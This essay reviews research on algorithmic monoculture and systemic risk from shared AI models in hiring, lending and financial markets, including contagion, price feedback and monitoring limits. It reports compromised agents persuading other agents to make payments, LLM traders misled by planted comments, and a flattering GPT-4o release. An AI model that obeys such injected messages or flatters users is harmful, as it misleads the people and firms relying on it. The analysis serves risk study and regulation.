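Jobs can go unfilled because firms pursue the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that share one set of scores and can interview only a few applicants each. Suppose three firms have time for one interview each, and the top three applicants have a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of passing. If every firm interviews the top scorer, they hire 0.9 people on average between them. If each interviews a different applicant, they hire 2.4. Firms that anticipate one another's choices will spread out, since a firm competing with one other for the top scorer has a 45% chance of making a hire, compared with 70% if it alone interviews the third applicant. Baek and colleagues find that when firms can interview few applicants, this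 strategic behaviour achieves almost the best possible total. But a firm needs to know how many others are interviewing each applicant, and learning this from its own records could take hundreds of cases. They suggest that the company running the algorithm should tell firms how much competition to expect.

The number of places also varies when each decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that polyculture would then give more people a place. They treat lending as roughly fixed, because lenders have only so much money, but a bank that approves any loan it expects to be profitable is applying a standard. Suppose somebody applies to ten such banks, and each bank's AI misjudges 10% of applicants:

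| | A sound applicant whom all ten refuse | An unsound applicant whom at least one approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AIs with independent errors | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| One shared AI | 10% | 10% |

The objection about exclusion is clearly right for sound applicants here. But polyculture lets unsound applicants shop around until a bank makes a mistake, which costs the banks money and may leave borrowers with debts they can't repay. Which system is better depends on how many applicants are unsound and how much harm a bad loan does.

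Records from the hiring supplier pymetrics support both sides. Its algorithms recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of recommendations wasn't fixed, and some people got none from any employer they tried. In 42 cases, employers used the same model, so a rejection by one meant a rejection by the other. But when Bommasani and colleagues scored 939 applicants with 495 of the company's models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. These are only recommendations, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

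Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture makes discrimination easier to find because one algorithm determines the results. The pymetrics data show that investigators can still miss it if they check only the overall results. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 0.8 standard that US regulators use. But about 11% of individual positions failed that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

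### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan's most original point is that a monoculture can use all the information in a polyculture. All the firms could use the same ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many others, for example by averaging them.

They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score was the candidate's true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms either took turns hiring one person each or filled ten posts each at the same time. Averaged over 1,000 runs, firms hired the best people in every case when they shared the ensemble. Their hires were almost as good with separate algorithms and noticeably worse with a single ordinary algorithm.

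The ensemble performs better than polyculture because it uses every estimate in every decision, whereas under polyculture each firm sees only its own. If 25 algorithms make independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.36, and adding more algorithms can't bring it below 0.35. Correlated errors weaken polyculture too, so the ensemble is still better in principle, but it is less worth paying for.

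Hedden and Raghavan admit that building such an ensemble may not be practical. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another searches their social media, the ensemble has to do both for every applicant, even if each adds only a little. To include the judgement of hiring managers, every manager would have to assess every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating the work. Competing firms also have little reason to share information that gives them an advantage. The simulation shows what a well-built shared algorithm could do, but firms deciding whether to delegate today have to choose among the models on sale.

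### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have hardly developed the most compelling objection to monoculture, which is that it can leave an algorithm's mistakes undiscovered. A decision-maker learns only about the options it tries. A bank, for example, finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have. If its algorithm underrates a type of borrower after a few unlucky loans, the bank may never lend to such borrowers again, and if every other bank uses the same algorithm, none of them will discover the mistake.

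Hedden and Raghavan model this with two options of unknown quality. At each step, somebody picks the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees the whole record, while under polyculture, several separate groups each see only their own. If the better option starts badly, a group may abandon it for good. Suppose each group has a 20% chance of doing this, given the same starting evidence. An observer who later pools the records of three groups will be misled only if all three made this mistake. The chance of that is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single shared record. Hedden and Raghavan prove that polyculture always has this advantage if the process runs for long enough.

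Polyculture makes the mistake discoverable, but it helps only if somebody pools the records. Otherwise, an average of 20% of the groups will still be stuck with the worse option, the same as the chance that everyone is stuck under monoculture.

Competition for the same people forces some exploration, because only one firm can hire the favourite and the others have to try someone else. To test whether this exploration is enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Polyculture still did better than an ordinary shared algorithm, both in the quality of hires and in how much an observer could learn from them. A shared ensemble led to much better hires than either, and the observer learned about as much as under polyculture. The simulation assumes that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, which real firms rarely reveal.

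A shared algorithm can also explore deliberately by raising the scores of candidates it has little data on. When researchers compared methods on hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, a method that did this selected a more diverse group than methods that took the candidates with the highest predicted scores. But each employer would rather let others do the experimenting. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn experiment on their users anyway, and that a few people who ignore the algorithm's advice can provide enough variety for everyone.

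### When the error is an accident

All of these arguments are about selection. If a shared algorithm overlooks the best engineer, somebody else gets the job, and the loss is the difference between the two engineers. In an accident, the whole loss remains. In version B of the 1,000-firm example, a shared fault costs every firm $100,000, and nobody gains what they lose, nor would a firm that avoided the fault. So neither a fixed number of places nor competition limits the harm.

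Combining algorithms is the one part of the defence that can carry over. Suppose there are three models, each with its own unrelated shared fault in one round out of 200:

| | Rounds with a shared fault that causes large losses | Loss in such a round |
|---|---|---|
| All firms use one model | 1 in 200 | $100 million |
| A third of the firms use each model | 1 in 67 | usually $33 million |
| All firms follow a majority of the three | 1 in 13,400 | $100 million |

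Spreading the firms across the models reduces losses in the worst rounds but not the average loss. If every firm instead follows the same majority vote of the models, the average loss nearly disappears, because a fault in one model matters only if another fails in the same round. The shared vote is also a monoculture, but it gives the best protection against accidents when measured by average loss.

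The calculation holds only if the three models' faults are unrelated and nothing else goes wrong. All 1,000 firms would rely on the same software to feed the models and count their votes. If that software had a fault in one round out of 200, the firms would lose $100 million about as often as in version B, despite paying for three models instead of one.

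## How shared errors become systemic risk

Shared errors become a systemic risk when failing together makes each failure more expensive or makes other firms fail too. This can happen because too many firms need repairs at once, because a failing firm harms the firms it deals with, or because firms all react to a falling price in ways that push it down further. In version B of the 1,000-firm example, a shared fault costs $100 million, but the loss is not systemic in this sense because each firm loses only what it would have lost if it had failed alone.

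### When repair is overloaded

Suppose accountants, engineers and lenders can help at most 100 failing firms in a round. Each failure still costs $100,000 if 100 or fewer firms fail, but $1 million if more than 100 do.

When people make the decisions, about 30 firms fail in a round, and almost never more than 100, so the expected loss stays at $3 million. With the AI, ordinary errors still cost an average of $0.5 million. A shared fault now costs $1 billion and occurs in one round in 200, which adds $5 million to the expected loss. The expected loss with the AI is therefore $5.5 million, even though it makes a third as many errors as people.

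Whether the firms act on this depends on who pays the extra $900,000 per failure. If outsiders pay it, such as customers who can't get at their money, each firm's own cost is still $1,000 with the AI and $3,000 with people, so all 1,000 firms delegate. Outsiders then lose an average of $4.5 million per round.

If the failing firms pay the cost of an overload themselves, the AI costs each firm $5,500 when everyone uses it, so firms go back to people until only about 70 still delegate to it. A shared fault then makes those 70 fail, and about 28 of the other 930 fail in the same round through ordinary human error, for a total close to 100. If one more firm delegated, the risk of an overload would cancel out the benefit it gained from the AI's lower error rate.

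At that point the expected loss across all the firms is about $3.06 million, slightly more than if nobody used the AI. Each firm that delegates makes an overload more likely for everyone, including the firms that rely on people, but has no reason to take that into account. Limiting delegation to 60 firms would reduce the expected loss to about $2.9 million. Making firms pay for their own failures therefore prevents the worst outcome, but it doesn't stop too many of them from delegating.

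### Contagion between linked firms

A failing firm can also bring down its suppliers, customers or lenders. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this for large groups of AI agents. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. Let *c* be the average number of links each agent has, and *q* the chance that a failure passes along any one of them. Each failure then causes *β* = *cq* further failures on average. If *β* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a large share *S* of all agents:

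> *S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*)

When *β* is 2, that share is 80%. Splitting the agents into four unconnected groups would limit an outbreak with a single starting point to 20%.

Contagion adds nothing to the shared fault in version B, which already hits every firm. It matters when a fault hits only some of them. If a share *g* fails at the start, the standard formula for the final share becomes:

> final share = 1 − (1 − *g*) × e^(−*β* × final share)

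Suppose the 1,000 firms are split evenly among three AIs and *β* is 0.5. A fault in one AI makes 333 firms fail directly, and about 140 more fail because of their links to those firms. A fault in the AI used by a firm's trading partners may therefore harm the firm even if it uses a different AI.

AI agents can also spread a fault by persuading one another. A compromised agent might tell another that a payment has been approved, and the second agent would then make the payment with its own valid permissions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links, which is below the outbreak threshold of 1. Persuasion adds 0.4, which brings the total, *β*, to 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. Someone who checked only the technical links would judge the system safe. The result assumes that a persuaded agent can infect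 others by both routes. If it could only pass on the message, this outbreak would die out.

Agents that imitate one another can fail together even if they use different models. Nagaraj and Lee describe some reassuring evidence from a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which AI models repeated a trading task first given to finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But instructions to maximise profit made the models somewhat more willing to follow the crowd, and nobody has tested whether they imitate more during a crisis.

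### Feedback through prices

In October 1987, investors held $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that sold shares as the market fell. The selling pushed prices down, which led the formulas to sell more. Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, studies whether AI investment advisers could cause the same problem. In the simplest version of the model, a price fall of 1% triggers enough selling to lower the price by a further *κ*%, and so on:

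> total fall = first fall / (1 − *κ*)

The fall doubles when *κ* is 0.5 and becomes five times as large when *κ* is 0.8. When *κ* is 1 or above, the fall never stops. In Kohli's full simulation, however, falls stop by themselves because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before.

The simulated advisers sell when the market becomes volatile or a client's losses pass a limit. When they managed 5% of the market, their trades lowered it by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When they managed 15%, their trades lowered it by at least 2.2%. Advisers that checked portfolios daily caused falls about 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by advisers with the same opinions that checked monthly. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only that would miss the problem.

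Kohli also replayed real share prices with the advisers added. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, they would have deepened that year's crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they would have made the market's low slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The advisers in these simulations follow fixed rules, so the results show what those rules could do, not how a language model would behave.

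### Language models as traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested real language models. They split each trader's action into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders of *N* traders each have variance *σ*² and their average correlation is *ρ*, then:

> variance of the average remainder = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

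The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't, so it sets a floor like the one insurers face when they cover many users of one model.

To estimate how much variance remains however many models are averaged, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap could explain and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, of which averaging could not remove 0.010. Averaging all seven models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

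Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies doesn't address the main cause of correlation.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, most of them small, so they are far from 21 independent observations. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to a price trend, so it isn't all error. Good models may correlate more because they respond correctly to the same evidence, while weak models' answers may be too erratic to correlate as much. The floor also won't rise if the remainders shrink enough to offset the higher correlation as models improve, and the experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

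Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market with one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each market, copies of a single model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more of these random traders the model replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most capable of the three did worst because it placed the smallest orders when the price was wrong. Similar behaviour helped here because all the traders had accurate information.

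In the last experiment, every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders alone. All the models' orders had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

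These are small experiments, with five runs per condition in the first market and three in the second. The misleading comments also told the traders to act on the lower value. A trader who obeyed would have aimed for a price of about 92 to 96 when the asset was worth 120, so the large errors partly reflect traders following instructions. There were no human traders for comparison, and no market mixed different models. Still, the experiments show how similarity among traders can help or harm. Traders correct the price faster when they all act on accurate information, but nobody is left to trade against them when the information is false.

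### Can monitoring replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for large losses. Suppose a group of agents shares a model, and with probability *p* a shared fault adds a loss of *M* to each of them. Let *μ* be the average loss from each agent's own errors. As the group grows, its expected shortfall per agent in the worst share *t* of cases approaches:

> loss floor = *M* × *p* / *t* + *μ*

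The formula holds if *p* is no larger than *t*. For the original version B, with *t* at 1%, it gives a floor of about $50,300 per firm, compared with an average loss of $1,000. With 1,000 firms, the expected shortfall is $51 million, or $51,000 per firm, which is already close to the floor.

Nagaraj and Lee claim that no amount of after-the-fact monitoring can lower the floor for harm that can't be undone. In their model, there are only two ways to lower it. One is to remove the agent's ability to do the harmful thing, for example by never giving it the password to the live database. The other is to reduce the share of agents exposed to the same fault. In their numerical example, the floor is 0.304 of one catastrophic loss, and exposing only a tenth of the agents would lower it to about 0.04.

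They make the same argument for a system that runs over time:

> chance of a catastrophe = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

If irreversible acts happen at a rate of one per 100 years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 9.5%. More monitors, faster reactions and lower alarm thresholds don't change this chance, because it depends only on the rate and the length of the period.

They don't appear because Nagaraj and Lee assume that an irreversible act takes no time and that its rate doesn't depend on anything a monitor does. The act is over by the time the monitor notices it. They acknowledge that their conclusion follows directly from this assumption. If the act took longer than a monitor needs to react, monitoring could stop some catastrophes. A bank could create this delay by holding every large payment for an hour.

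Nagaraj and Lee classify such a delay as prevention, along with a rule that a doctor must approve an AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Their claim is therefore less radical than it sounds, since many people would call required approval a form of monitoring. Approval works because it comes before the act. In an earlier simulation in the same work, where reviewers can block irreversible acts, more review makes catastrophes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. About 6.6 in 10,000 sessions still end in catastrophe, or 660 a year for a system with a million sessions a year.

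The practical advice is sound for acts that really are instantaneous, such as deleting a database that has no backup. For other acts, a firm has to compare how long the act takes with how long it takes somebody to notice and intervene. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration, so the floors aren't forecasts. They also point out that the most important number, the chance of a shared fault, is the hardest to estimate because there may have been only one such event or none.

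### Using more models

The obvious remedy is for firms to use different AIs. Suppose several AIs are available, all as accurate as the one in version B, and each has its own unrelated shared fault in one round out of 200. With the limit of 100 repairs, the results are:

| Number of AIs | Firms using each | Rounds with more than 100 failures | Expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | $5.5 million |
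| 3 | about 333 | 1 in 67 | $5.5 million |
| 12 | about 83 | 1 in 630 | $1.2 million |
| 25 | 40 | 1 in 3,800 | $1.0 million |

Going from one AI to three does not help on average. Each fault hits a third as many firms, but faults happen three times as often, and each one still overloads the repairers. Variety helps only when each AI has so few users that a fault in it doesn't cause an overload. If failures also spread between firms, each AI would need to have even fewer users. With *β* at 0.5, a fault that initially hits 83 firms would eventually affect about 149.

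Limiting each AI's market share can force this variety, but it works well only if there are enough good AIs to choose from. If there were only one AI and it could serve at most 60 firms, the other 940 would have to rely on people, and the expected loss would fall only from $3 million to $2.9 million. Real models also share weaknesses, so even 12 of them would have some related faults.

In Kohli's simulations, variety among providers reduced the damage from an attack on one of them. When an attacker fed false information to a single provider's models, the market fell by 1.05% if 80% of the advisers used that provider, 0.67% if 40% did and 0.19% if 10% did. But switching from today's concentrated market to ten equal providers changed the worst market-wide selling by only 0.2%, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

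The second result depends heavily on how the simulation works. The choice of provider affects which shares an adviser prefers, but separate automatic rules, which are the same for every provider, decide when the adviser cuts all its shareholdings at once. If language models made that decision, using different ones might reduce the selling. The result is a useful warning that firms with different models can still share the software around them, but it doesn't show that variety among models is useless.

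### The cost of forced variety

The main objection to forcing firms to use different models is that most firms would have to use worse ones. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, because each firm wants the most capable model even if everyone would be safer with a mixture.

Whether variety is worth a higher error rate depends on what happens when firms fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms can use 25 different AIs instead of the single best one only if they accept an error rate of 2% instead of 1%, and all the additional errors are independent. If a failure always costs $100,000, variety doubles the expected loss from $1 million to $2 million, so it isn't worth it. But if more than 100 failures cause an overload, the expected loss is about $2.1 million with the 25 worse AIs and $5.5 million with the best one. Firms would still resist variety if outsiders paid for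 the overload, because each firm's own expected cost would rise from $1,000 to $2,000.

A regulator would therefore need evidence of an overload or some other interaction before forcing firms to use worse models. It should also avoid variety for its own sake. When Kohli added random noise to the advisers' opinions to make them differ, the largest amount made market-wide selling 12% worse and cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year, mainly because they traded far more.

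### Staged updates, circuit breakers and stress tests

Other remedies leave firms free to use the best model. For example, a supplier can release an update to a few customers first, which lowers the floor during the rollout because fewer firms are exposed. If 50 of the 1,000 firms received a faulty update first and noticed the fault immediately, they would lose about $5 million, instead of the $1 billion that all 1,000 would lose together.

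Staging an update limits the damage only if the fault appears while few firms have the update. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before release, but they liked it, so their reactions didn't reveal the fault. Staging also can't help with a fault that has been in the model from the start and appears only during a rare event, since by then every firm has the same version.

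Circuit breakers pause or limit activity once it passes some level. They can stop the reaction to a shared fault from making things worse, though they don't make the fault itself less likely. In Kohli's simulation, limiting the advisers' total daily trading reduced the worst market-wide selling by 35%. Spreading large trades over five days reduced it by 24%, and giving advisers different selling thresholds and risk settings reduced it by 52%. All three together reduced it by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Combining them also meant that the trading limit applied on 0.7% of days instead of 14.6%.

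In version B, all the firms make their errors at the same moment, so a circuit breaker has no second wave to stop. A pause might still protect them if the fault continued into later rounds, but the firms would need some way to carry on without the AI. If they all switched back to people who had lost the skill to make these decisions, the pause could cause a new wave of errors.

Stress tests don't lower the floor either, but they can show who would be unable to pay for it and how close the system is to an overload. A reverse stress test seems best suited to shared faults. As Nagaraj and Lee explain, it starts from the system's failure and works backwards to what would cause it. In the example, the tester would first find out that the repairers can handle 100 failing firms, then look for any AI, software supplier or security tool with more than 100 users. She wouldn't need to know how often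 it fails, which nobody knows.

Kohli proposes an index that could help regulators estimate how much damage to expect, based on the total daily trading of AI advisers, market volatility and how strongly trades move prices. In 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide selling in cases not used to fit it, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. The same simulation generated all of those economies, so the index still needs to be tested on real trades. It measures only selling pressure, so a regulator worried about a single provider's failure would still need to measure concentration.

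### What financial authorities say

Financial authorities have recognised the danger for several years. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, published a report in 2024, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published one in April 2025. According to Kohli, both identify herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability.

The European Systemic Risk Board oversees risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by its scientific advisers on the danger that institutions using similar models will behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs. The report is not a decision by the Board itself.

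The floor calculations support the authorities' concern about concentration, but concentration is only part of the problem. In the example, three equal providers are no safer on average than one. Kohli's results suggest that regulators should pay as much attention to automatic selling rules as to which models firms buy.

Supervisors also have to decide whom to hold responsible. The Mills Review, written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in 2026, warns that when a decision is delegated to AI, the regulator may be unable to identify anyone responsible for it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the bank knows how it uses the model, but neither may know enough to prevent a failure. They argue that reviewing a bank's conduct afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk, and that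 regulation should also cover the companies that supply the AI.

Covering suppliers would make most of these remedies easier to apply. A bank can't roll out an update in stages if its supplier releases it to everyone at once, and it doesn't know how many of its competitors use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee propose that an organisation keep a register of which models, instructions, tools and passwords its agents share. A regulator that wanted to limit how many firms could fail together would need a similar register for the whole industry.
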